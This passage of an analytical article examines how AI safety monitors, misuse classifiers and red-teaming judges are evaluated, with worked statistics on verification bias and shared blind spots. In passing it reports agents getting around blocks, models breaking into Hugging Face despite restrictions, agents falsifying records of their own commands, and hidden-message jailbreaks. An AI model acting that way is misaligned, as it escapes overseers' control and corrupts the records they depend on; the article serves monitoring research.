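Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, but a user wants to know the risk across all sessions. The share among flagged sessions can differ from the overall risk if the pipeline flags one kind of session more readily. In the invented figures below, both modes are equally safe.

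| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions the pipeline flags | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The pipeline might flag auto mode sessions more often if, for example, it reacted to the agent's attempts to get around a block. It could also flag them less often, in which case auto mode's real advantage would be larger than the published one. Anthropic's announcement does not give the two flag rates, so we can't tell from the percentages which is true. The percentages also exclude any harm in sessions that the pipeline never flagged.

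Other differences between the groups could bias the result in either direction. Auto mode was not yet the default in May and June, so its users had chosen it. Developers who work on production databases may have preferred to approve each action themselves, and their sessions would then offer more opportunities for serious damage. But auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, and a longer session has more chances to go wrong.

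Using a model as the grader could favour auto mode. If the grader and auto mode's classifier both misclassify some type of harmful action as harmless, the classifier will allow it and the grader will score it as low severity. Having humans grade a random sample of sessions from each mode, both flagged and unflagged, would remove most of these doubts.

### Ordinary traffic as a stand-in for harmless traffic

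The same assumption can affect how false alarms are measured. A company may run a new monitor on ordinary traffic and count every flag as a mistake because nobody has found anything wrong with that traffic. But the earlier method may have missed the danger.

The false-alarm rate may hardly change, as in the million-case example, but engineers may adjust the monitor to stop flagging real dangers. People can correct this error fairly easily by reading every flagged action. Recall is harder to correct because any missed dangers are among the far more numerous actions that the monitor didn't flag.

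### Re-examining only the disagreements

In medical testing, discrepant resolution means using a third method to decide which of two methods is right when they disagree, and saving money by accepting the cases on which they agree. The FDA advises against using it to calculate a test's accuracy and calls it "just a more complicated wrong solution".

Its guidance returns to the 220 people who took both a new test and a comparator. The two tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. Checking the nine disagreements against the reference standard shows that the new test was right in eight and the comparator in one. If the manufacturer changes the comparator's eight wrong results to the correct ones, the new test appears to agree with the "truth" for 219 of 220 people, or 99.5%.

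The new test is right about 212 people, or 96.4%. The reported figure is higher because the manufacturer never re-examined the seven people both tests got wrong. The effect on sensitivity is larger. The revised table implies 45 out of 46, or 98%, but the true figure is 44 out of 51, or 86%.

This procedure can raise the measured agreement but never lower it, because it re-examines only the disagreements. As the FDA notes, even resolving them by coin toss would make the new test look better. About half of the nine disagreements would become agreements, which would raise the apparent agreement to about 98%.

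If the third method is a reference standard, re-examining the disagreements shows which of the two tests is right more often, but not by how much. The FDA says researchers must also check at least some of the cases on which the tests agree to get an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

Researchers still use the procedure. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes further testing of 62 results on which a new test for brain infections disagreed with its comparators. The new test's positive agreement rose to 95.3%, although 34 of the discrepancies remained unresolved. Some audits of red-teaming judges have a related gap because people label only the outputs that the judge flagged.

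### Agreement among models in C-SafeQA

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful version of this approach in C-SafeQA, a Chinese-language benchmark of 37,660 replies by four chatbots to risky questions. Many of the questions are disguised to get past safety training. Each reply is labelled safe, unsafe or disputed. Three language models give the initial verdicts, and the amount of further checking depends on how far they agree.

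| The three models' verdicts | Provisional label | Share that experts check |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | The shared verdict | 20% |
| Two against one | A fourth model's verdict | 40% |
| All different | A fourth model's verdict | 80% |

Three safety experts label the sampled replies without seeing one another's verdicts, then discuss any differences. Their decision overrides the models'.

Unlike discrepant resolution, this design includes a random check of the unanimous cases, but the experts correct only the labels of the replies they read. Suppose the models agree on 30,000 replies and are wrong about 2% of them, which makes 600 errors. The experts read 6,000 of these replies and correct about 120 errors, and the other 480 stay in the answer key. The benchmark could use the check to estimate the error rate among the unread replies and adjust the scores, as Begg and Greenes adjust for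 missing biopsies, but it uses the labels as they stand. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that by concentrating on disagreements, the review can miss systematic errors that the labelling models share.

One of their results shows how much could depend on this. They used the labels to score seven safety judges that had not helped write them. All seven did badly on acrostics, in which the first characters of each line spell out a hidden message. On one type of acrostic question, the labels mark 976 of 1,076 replies as unsafe, and no judge caught more than about 26% of those 976.

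This weakness was discovered because the labelling process recognised the hidden messages. If the three labelling models had also missed them, they would have agreed that most of these replies were safe. The experts would have read about a fifth of those replies, and the seven judges' wrong verdicts on the rest would have been scored as correct.

### Auditing unflagged cases at random

The direct remedy is to have people check a random sample of unflagged cases. This satisfies the condition for the Begg and Greenes correction, because chance alone decides which cases they read. However, the sample must be large when dangerous cases are rare.

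Suppose a monitor has let 10 million sessions through. Reviewers read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find nothing dangerous. If one unflagged session in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of finding none in a sample of 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. But one in 1,000 of 10 million sessions is 10,000, so the monitor could still have missed about 10,000 dangerous sessions. In general, if an audit of n randomly chosen cases finds nothing, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

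The effect on recall depends on how many dangerous sessions the monitor caught. If it caught 1,000, its recall could be as low as 1,000 / 11,000, or 9%. The table shows what the company could claim after clean audits of various sizes.

| Unflagged sessions audited, none dangerous | Misses still possible at 95% confidence | Recall the company can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10,000 | At least 9% |
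| 30,000 | 1,000 | At least 50% |
| 270,000 | 111 | At least 90% |

Pistillo and colleagues give Anthropic's review rate as 50 transcripts a week. At that rate, reviewers would need over a year for the smallest of these audits and about a century for the largest. A company could have a language model read the transcripts instead, but any cases that both the model and the monitor miss would stay hidden.

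The estimate is also unstable, as Cronin and Vickers would predict. If the 3,000 sessions contain no misses, the corrected recall is 100%. If they contain one, that session represents about 3,300 others, and the corrected recall drops to 23%. A company that reports 100% should report the lower limit of 9% next to it.

These calculations assume that the reviewers recognise every dangerous session they read. If they recognise only half, the limit on misses doubles to 20,000 and the recall the company can claim falls to about 5%. The transcripts may also be incomplete or falsified. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Charnock and colleagues report that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents used techniques for falsifying the record of their own commands.

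### Choosing where to look

Auditors can find more misses with the same number of audits by dividing the unflagged sessions into groups, called strata, and sampling the riskier ones more heavily. Suppose the monitor gives each session a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Among 10 million unflagged sessions, it has missed 1,000 dangerous ones, 900 of which are in the 100,000 that scored just below the threshold. A simple random audit of 3,000 sessions would probably find none of the misses. If the auditors take 2,000 from the near-threshold group and 1,000 from the other 9.9 million, they can expect to find about 18.

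They must then weight the results. Each session they read in the near-threshold group represents 50, so 18 misses in the sample suggest about 900 in the group. If they ignored the weights and applied the rate of 18 in 3,000 to all 10 million sessions, they would estimate 60,000 misses. The FDA gives the same warning about medical studies that check some groups more than others.

This audit is good at showing that recall is low but poor at showing that it is high. The monitor caught 1,000 dangerous sessions and missed about 900 near the threshold, so its recall can't be much above 50%, or about 65% after allowing for sampling error. But the auditors read only 1,000 of the 9.9 million low-scoring sessions, so up to 30,000 misses could remain there, three times as many as a simple random audit that found no misses would leave possible. Any blind spot is likely to be in that group, because a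 monitor gives low scores to types of danger it fails to recognise.

It is therefore better to base at least some strata on something other than the monitor's output, such as what the agent was able to do. If 9 million of the 10 million sessions ran with no access to anything they could damage, the auditors could take all 3,000 from the remaining million. If they found no misses, there could still be up to about 1,000 instead of 10,000, and the company could claim a recall of at least 50% instead of 9%. Another approach, capture-recapture, estimates the number of misses from the overlap between what several methods catch, but it requires assumptions about how the methods' errors are related.

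The company would need good evidence that the nine million sessions were harmless. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were also running under restrictions that should have kept them off the internet.

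## Labels written by earlier models, in misuse classifiers and in red-teaming

The earlier method is often a language model. A misuse classifier needs tens of thousands of labelled examples, and automated red-teaming produces more replies than people can read, so developers use an existing model to label the data. They can then use its labels to train or test a newer monitor, or to count how many attacks succeeded.

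### How a verdict becomes a label

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the output of a larger one, the teacher. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) document each step of the process for a family of misuse classifiers that run on ordinary computers. They collected about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. Llama Guard 3 8B, an open misuse classifier from Meta, then assigned each prompt to one of seven categories of harm or to none, which took about eight hours. They used these assignments as the training labels, and used the datasets' original labels as little more than a check.

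Such a step can change many labels. In *Protect* (2025), which describes safety classifiers for businesses, the teacher model's labels differed from about 21% of the original labels and replaced them before training. The replacements mainly cleared items that the original labels had marked as failing a safety check. The paper treats these changes as corrections, and many probably were. But any harmful item cleared by mistake would train the new classifier to let harmful content through.

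Cruz Filho and colleagues found two blind spots in their teacher model. It often failed to recognise personal information in 1,711 synthetic records that were made to contain it, and it marked as safe about 240 prompts from two collections that contain only harmful requests. In both cases the correct labels were known from the source of the data. The researchers corrected or dropped these examples, but they warn that "the teacher is a ceiling" and that the student models inherit its other blind spots.

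### The teacher's ceiling

A student model scored against its teacher's verdicts loses marks for catching what the teacher missed, as does any monitor scored against labels from the method it is compared with. Its score can therefore understate its ability. Whether the student can actually outperform the teacher depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes.

Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous prompts, 100 of each of ten kinds, and two teachers that each catch 800. One misses 20 prompts of each kind at random. The other misses every prompt of two kinds and catches the rest. A student that can't tell prompts of the same kind apart will learn the more common label for each kind.

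| | Teacher with random errors | Teacher with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts the teacher catches | 800 | 800 |
| Dangerous prompts the student catches | 1,000 | 800 |
| Student's true recall | 100% | 80% |
| Student's catches that count as false alarms against the teacher's labels | 200 | 0 |

The student on the left is more accurate than its teacher because the correct labels outnumber the random mistakes. It still scores worse than the student on the right, which has learned its teacher's blind spot and agrees with that teacher perfectly.

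Experiments support the claim about random errors. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) reports on small classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels for 14 text-classification tasks. The researchers had GPT-4 label each text repeatedly, then removed the examples on which its answer changed, about 250 of the 1,250 training examples per task. This did not improve the classifiers, and their average F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell by 0.004. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of misuse classifiers, similarly credits distillation with filtering out noisy annotations. However, a model with a blind spot may give the same wrong answer every time, and removing inconsistent labels leaves such errors in place.

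Cruz Filho and colleagues avoided using the teacher to label their test set. The 5,761 harmful prompts came from other benchmarks, whose labels they converted to the seven categories without measuring how faithful the conversion was. They took the 600 harmless prompts from the same sources as the training data but set them aside before training.

| | Harmful prompts caught | Recall | False-alarm rate |
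|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 4,241 | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| DistilBERT (student) | 4,442 | 77.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (student) | 4,078 | 70.8% | 3.8% |

DistilBERT caught 201 more harmful prompts than its teacher, so it caught at least 201 that the teacher missed. If the teacher had labelled the test, all of those would have counted as false alarms, and the teacher would have scored 100%.

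This doesn't make DistilBERT the better classifier, because it also flags harmless prompts about twice as often. Its extra catches may come from a greater tendency to flag prompts in general. The training gave extra weight to the rarer, harmful categories, which has a large effect. Another student in the family caught 49% of harmful prompts with that weighting and 26% without it.

In the same test, the teacher and the students all did very badly at identifying harmful advice, with recall of around 14%. Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the definition of the category, since models of very different sizes fail on it. They may be right, but every student learned from the same teacher, so the students would probably all fail even if only the teacher were at fault. Failures by models with a different training history would be better evidence that the definition is the problem.

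### From Claude 3.5 to an activation probe

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, meaning the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. It costs almost nothing to run, because the model computes those numbers anyway. In 2025 Anthropic compared probes and other cheap monitors with full classifiers at detecting requests for help with biological weapons. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give enough detail to trace where the labels came from:

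1. A written "constitution" set out which kinds of content were permitted and which were restricted.
2. Claude 3.5 models followed it to write about 70,000 prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons and half harmless. The researchers varied these with translations, ciphers and known jailbreak templates.
3. For an earlier project, Anthropic had used the same process to train classifiers, including an output classifier that reads a model's replies.
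4. In that project, red-teamers attacked Claude 3.5 models. The output classifier determined which attacks had drawn a harmful reply, and about 2,500 of those prompts became harmful test cases.
5. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probes on the prompts from step 2 and tested them on the cases from step 4. They added about 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, and a set of harmless prompts.

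The 2,500 cases exclude successful attacks whose replies the output classifier judged harmless, so the test can't show whether a probe would have caught them. The effect on the results is probably limited. The probes read prompts and the output classifier reads replies, so they may fail on different attacks. The other 4,000 cases don't depend on the output classifier, because each began as a question already known to be dangerous. However, some of the disguises used for those questions also appeared in the training data.

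The low-compute monitors did well when compared on recall at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. The best probes roughly matched a separate classifier that needs 2% of the main model's computation, and retraining only the main model's last layer slightly outperformed a classifier that needs 25%. When a low-compute monitor screened the prompts and passed the suspicious ones to the most compute-intensive classifier, total computation fell by more than a factor of ten with no significant loss of performance.

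The red-teamers behind these results were attacking different models and did not know about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues call for testing the probes against people who target them directly before anyone deploys them.

### When a model labels or writes the test

A model can also label a benchmark on which it is later tested. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, used GPT-4 this way for BELLS, a benchmark of misuse classifiers. BELLS contains 990 prompts, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions of them. GPT-4 labeled the prompts first, then two AI safety experts reviewed the labels and had to agree on every borderline or harmful one.

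The benchmark compared specialised products with general-purpose models that were asked whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 scored highest at 0.926, ahead of Grok 2 at 0.896. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820. Mariaccia and colleagues kept a separate set of prompts for evaluating GPT-4 but acknowledge that it may still have had "a slight advantage".

Such an advantage would matter in the false-alarm rate for benign prompts, which determines half of the score. Detection determines the other half, and GPT-4 and Grok 2 were almost equal on it. GPT-4 led because its false-alarm rate was 1.5%, against 7.2% for Grok 2, a difference of about 19 prompts in 330. The paper specifies manual verification for the borderline and harmful sets, so GPT-4's labels may have been checked least in the benign set. If GPT-4 had wrongly labeled a prompt benign and nobody corrected it, any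 rival that flagged the prompt would have been scored as raising a false alarm.

Other evidence suggests that the effect was small. DeepSeek V3 had no part in the labelling, yet its false-alarm rate was even lower, at 0.7%. GPT-4 caught only about 87% of the harmful prompts, so the answer key was not a copy of its verdicts. The other five general-purpose models in the ranking also scored above every specialised product, though Mistral Large only narrowly.

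BELLS found a weakness similar to the one shared by Llama Guard and the models trained on its labels. GPT-4 caught 30% of harmful requests for expert advice and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 20%, far below their results for most other categories. Neither model learned from Llama Guard's labels, so a badly defined category is a more likely explanation for the weakness, although the two studies define harmful advice differently.

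A year later, the main finding of BELLS no longer fully held. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems and found that the best specialised classifiers now matched general-purpose models on undisguised content. On disguised requests, general-purpose models balanced detection and false alarms better.

A model can also influence a test by writing some of its prompts. In the first run by Waibl and colleagues, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful content and won by a wide margin. An uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic part of the test, so they suspected that the monitor was picking up traces of a related model's writing. They then used a model from outside the test to rewrite the 380 synthetic prompts. The Mistral monitor's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. People had confirmed that the prompts were harmful,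 so the labels weren't the problem. The Mistral monitor remained among the leaders on the finished benchmark, so most of its performance did not depend on those traces.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had also filtered the synthetic prompts before people saw them. If it failed to detect a subtle kind of harm, the synthetic prompts would not include that kind. However, about two-thirds of the harmful prompts in the test came from people or earlier datasets.

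Behaviour monitors have the same problem. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* is about detecting AI agents that knowingly pursue goals their users would not want. The researchers told some agents to commit sabotage and gave others honest instructions, but the agents didn't always comply, so the instructions alone were poor labels. The researchers then used language models to search the transcripts for wrong labels, and people reviewed most of the flagged cases. This tends to correct obvious mistakes and leave subtle ones. The write-up says the labelling models "likely share blind spots" with the monitors under test, which inflates the monitors' scores.

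It illustrates the size of the effect with an example in which 4% of labels are wrong and the monitor classifies 60% of those cases correctly. It estimates that accuracy is inflated by at most about 0.8 percentage points, but the worst case is twice that. Of 1,000 transcripts, 40 have wrong labels, and the monitor classifies 24 of those correctly. If the labelling process corrects only those 24 labels, the monitor agrees with the label in all 40 cases despite being wrong in 16, so its measured accuracy is 1.6 points too high.

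The project also ran into the opposite error. An early version of the test data relied on a single labelling prompt, which covered only agents cheating on their tasks. When the researchers ran their monitor on this data, it found several cases of scheming that the labels had missed. The researchers would have counted these as false alarms if nobody had read the transcripts.

### AutoMonitor-Bench

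Developers can reduce their dependence on a labelling model by building cases whose answers they already know. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for much of *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a benchmark of 3,010 cases. Each case of misconduct is paired with a harmless response to the same task.

| Type of misconduct | Cases, including harmless ones | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking safety rules or permissions | 1,172 | Earlier human preferences between two replies, and existing pairs of secure and insecure code |
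| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | Questions with known answers, asked with and without a misleading hint |
| Specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored) | 876 | Planted loopholes, with two people reviewing the responses |

The sycophancy labels depend least on any monitor. Yang and colleagues kept a case only if a model answered correctly without the hint and then switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. For specification gaming, both reviewers had to agree that the model had exploited the loophole, which makes the labels more reliable but may exclude subtle cases.

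The human preferences are a weaker source of labels. They come from an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two replies. A preference only ranks the replies, so the rejected one may be harmless or the chosen one harmful, and a monitor that judged such a pair correctly would be marked wrong.

The 22 models tested had miss rates from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Most were best at detecting breaches of safety rules and often missed sycophancy. Asking a model to quote evidence for its verdict reduced its misses on safety breaches but sharply increased its false alarms.

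Yang and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor, using a separate set of 153,581 examples. Training it on insecure code cut its miss rate for insecure code from 59% to zero, with a 3% false-alarm rate. But its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. After training on the whole set, it still missed 70% of those cases. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern.

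A test drawn from the same source as the training data would have made the monitor look nearly perfect. This can happen even when every label is correct, because a dataset reflects what its creators chose to look for as well as their mistakes. If an earlier classifier was not designed to detect specification gaming, a student model trained and tested on its data can become worse at detecting such gaming with no drop in its test score.

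### Automated and human red-teaming

Red-teaming needs harmfulness labels only for the replies, because every prompt is already known to seek a harmful one. In automated red-teaming, a judge supplies these labels, and the attacker model commonly uses them to improve its next attempt, as *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) identifies the main measure of performance as the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed.

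The judge therefore both counts the successes and steers the search. If it doesn't recognise some kind of harmful reply, it counts those replies as failed attacks, and the attacker learns to abandon the approach that produced them. A human red-teamer who read the replies might have pursued that approach.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares human and automated attacks without relying on a judge. It analyses 214,271 attempts at 30 "capture the flag" challenges on Crucible, a platform developed by Dreadnode. Attackers usually prove success by obtaining a secret that the designers hid. Automated attempts made up only 5.2% of the total and succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual attempts.

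This is good evidence that automation works on such problems, but automation may not explain the whole gap of about 22 points. Participants chose their own methods, so more skilled attackers may have been more likely to automate, or people may have written scripts mainly for challenges that suited scripting. A randomised comparison would separate these explanations. The challenges also contained planted weaknesses, so the success rates don't show how well either method finds unknown ones.

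The same limit applies when a company checks an automated red-teaming system against failures that people have found. Suppose human red-teamers have found 50 failures in a model, and the automated system finds 45 of these and 30 others. Its rediscovery rate, which is another name for positive agreement, is 90%. The 30 new failures don't raise this rate, and any failures that both methods missed don't lower it.

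The omissions are unlikely to be random. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* cites research in which the best attacker models performed about as well as experienced human red-teamers. It also notes that people often fail to discover unnatural-looking inputs that automated methods find by using the target model's internals. A list of human discoveries will therefore contain few such inputs. An automated system that only imitates human attackers could score well at rediscovering the attacks on the list and still miss these inputs.

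### A Coin Flip for Safety

The success rates of automated red-teaming are only as reliable as the judge. Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a fixed set of replies, and agreement is generally high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests whether this accuracy holds in actual red-teaming, where conditions differ in three ways: attacks can produce garbled or unusual text, each target model has its own style, and some subjects are harder to judge than others.

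The researchers put 100 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench to four open models, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used five attack methods. One repeated the request, and the others altered it, one of them guided by a judge's scores.

People then rated replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and replies rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. The ratings measured willingness to comply rather than the quality of the help, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. Of the 6,642 replies, the researchers labelled 2,370 and hired annotators to label the other 4,272. The researchers checked 90 of the annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

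They compared these labels with the verdicts of four widely used judges. On a set of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unaltered requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. The other judges' accuracy was also often close to 50%.

Making the judges stricter or more lenient would not have solved the problem. On replies from the Llama model, a judge called JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't help much either, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

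These errors distort comparisons between attacks. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any reply it produces, so an attack that makes more attempts has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one "success". One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it had the highest success rate, but it dropped to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that were right.

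The study suggests collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. It also offers a set of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable, averaging 70% accuracy. Using this set makes comparisons between attacks more trustworthy but leaves out the requests that judges handle worst. A second set, intended for testing new judges, contains 971 replies that at most one of the four judges got right.

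The study's main weakness is how the researchers chose replies for people to read. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, screened every reply first, and people saw only the ones it flagged. The researchers explain that most attacks fail and that reading thousands of refusals would have used up their budget. But this selection again introduces verification bias, which affects the results in two ways.

First, it makes the judges look less accurate than they would be on all replies. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies (22%) harmful and the other 5,205 harmless. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) Every harmless reply in the sample had therefore misled one judge, and the sample contained few of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The finding that judges are close to chance applies to these difficult replies and isn't an estimate of judges' overall accuracy. It still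 matters because these replies determine an attack's success rate.

Second, the study can't measure StrongREJECT's misses. Multiplying a success rate by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add the successes that the judge missed, so the correction can only lower the figure. In an invented example, an attack produces 10,000 replies and the judge flags 500, of which 110 are harmful, so the corrected count is 110. If just 1% of the other 9,500 replies are harmful, the true count is 95 higher, at 205. The ranking of the attacks could also change if the judge misses more of one attack's successes than another's.

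## Why different monitors miss the same cases

Two monitors can miss the same cases even if neither was trained on the other's labels. They may have been trained on similar data, rely on the same superficial cue, or receive the same incomplete record of events. Some cases are also hard to detect by any method. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when many hoped that separately written programs would fail on different inputs.

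### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. This would make the system much more reliable if the versions failed independently. Two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on only one in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program,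 which had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. Given the programs' individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures had been independent. They failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

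The answer key was itself a program, so it could have been wrong. But if it had been wrong where all 27 versions were right, all 27 would have appeared to fail together, and no more than eight ever did.

Some of the versions that failed together contained the same mistake. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those cases.

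The common mistakes appeared in versions from both universities, so teaching at one university can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem were harder for everyone, or that testing had removed the more unusual mistakes and left the common ones. In a follow-up analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce such failures.

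Proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment was limited, since students wrote short programs for a single problem. It also does not show that extra versions are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which revisits the method for programs written by AI, cites later work in which several versions still improved reliability although their failures were not independent. It is a mistake, however, to calculate the improvement as if the failures were independent.

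Knight and Leveson also criticised a testing shortcut that closely resembles a benchmark built on an earlier monitor's verdicts. Some engineers had proposed running two versions of a program on many inputs and treating their output as correct whenever they agreed. Two earlier experiments had done this, so they could not have detected an error that both versions made.

### Measuring the overlap

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, because two accurate monitors will agree on most cases anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for accuracy:

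error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of cases on which both monitors are right or both are wrong. "Expected" is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated, which is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) for monitors with accuracies a₁ and a₂. The result is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 if the monitors are wrong on exactly the same cases.

Suppose two monitors each misjudge 100 of 1,000 cases. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be wrong on 10 cases and both to be right on 810, so they would agree on 82% of cases. If they are actually both wrong on 60 cases, they are both right on 860 and agree on 92%. Their error consistency is then (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

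A company may care more about how many errors two monitors share than about how similar they are overall. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate this for two models that judge whether claims are true. The same formula works for monitors that miss dangerous cases:

shared misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two monitors' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the miss rates are 10% and 5%, monitors with uncorrelated misses would both miss 0.5% of dangerous cases. With a correlation of 0.3, they would both miss about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, ten times the uncorrelated figure, and is reached when the weaker monitor misses everything the better one does.

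One monitor can miss nearly everything another misses even when their misses are only weakly correlated. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, the correlation between the testers' misses and auto mode's was only 0.09, and their error consistency was 0.02. Yet the testers missed 95% of the commands that auto mode missed, because they approved most commands of any kind.

### Errors that language models have in common

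Goel and colleagues looked for shared errors in the multiple-choice answers of 130 language models. They used CAPA, a refined version of error consistency that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account. To limit the effect of models trained on one another, they compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models.

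The researchers also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges tended to accept more answers from models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

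Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that different models often make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among three wrong options. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

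Neither paper tested safety monitors, and most of their evidence comes from exam questions. The 60% figure does not carry over to monitors that answer only yes or no, because two such monitors that are both wrong about a case must give the same answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which is closer to how companies use judges, reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. Together, the nine are worth about as much as 2.2 independent judges, according to a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item.

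Some of those 51 may be mistakes in the answer key, because a wrong label makes every correct judge look wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a study of rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible label errors, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

People's errors may be less correlated than those of models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

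Later tests suggest that pairing monitors from different developers does little to prevent shared misses. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using probes that read each model's internal state to determine whether it treated a claim as true. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In their formula, about half of the shared error comes from the models' individual error rates, which mixing families does not reduce.

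Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, compared 24 monitors and found that the more skilled ones agreed more and that combining monitors from different families brought no detectable gain. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), panels of judges from several families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. For a company choosing a second monitor, accuracy therefore seems to matter more than who developed it.

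Shared training data is a plausible reason why models from different developers miss the same cases. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* found that models whose training data or tasks overlapped tended to represent information more similarly. This evidence is indirect because models with similar representations need not have the same misses. Labels inherited from an earlier classifier can cause shared misses more directly.

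### Monitors that depend on explicit wording

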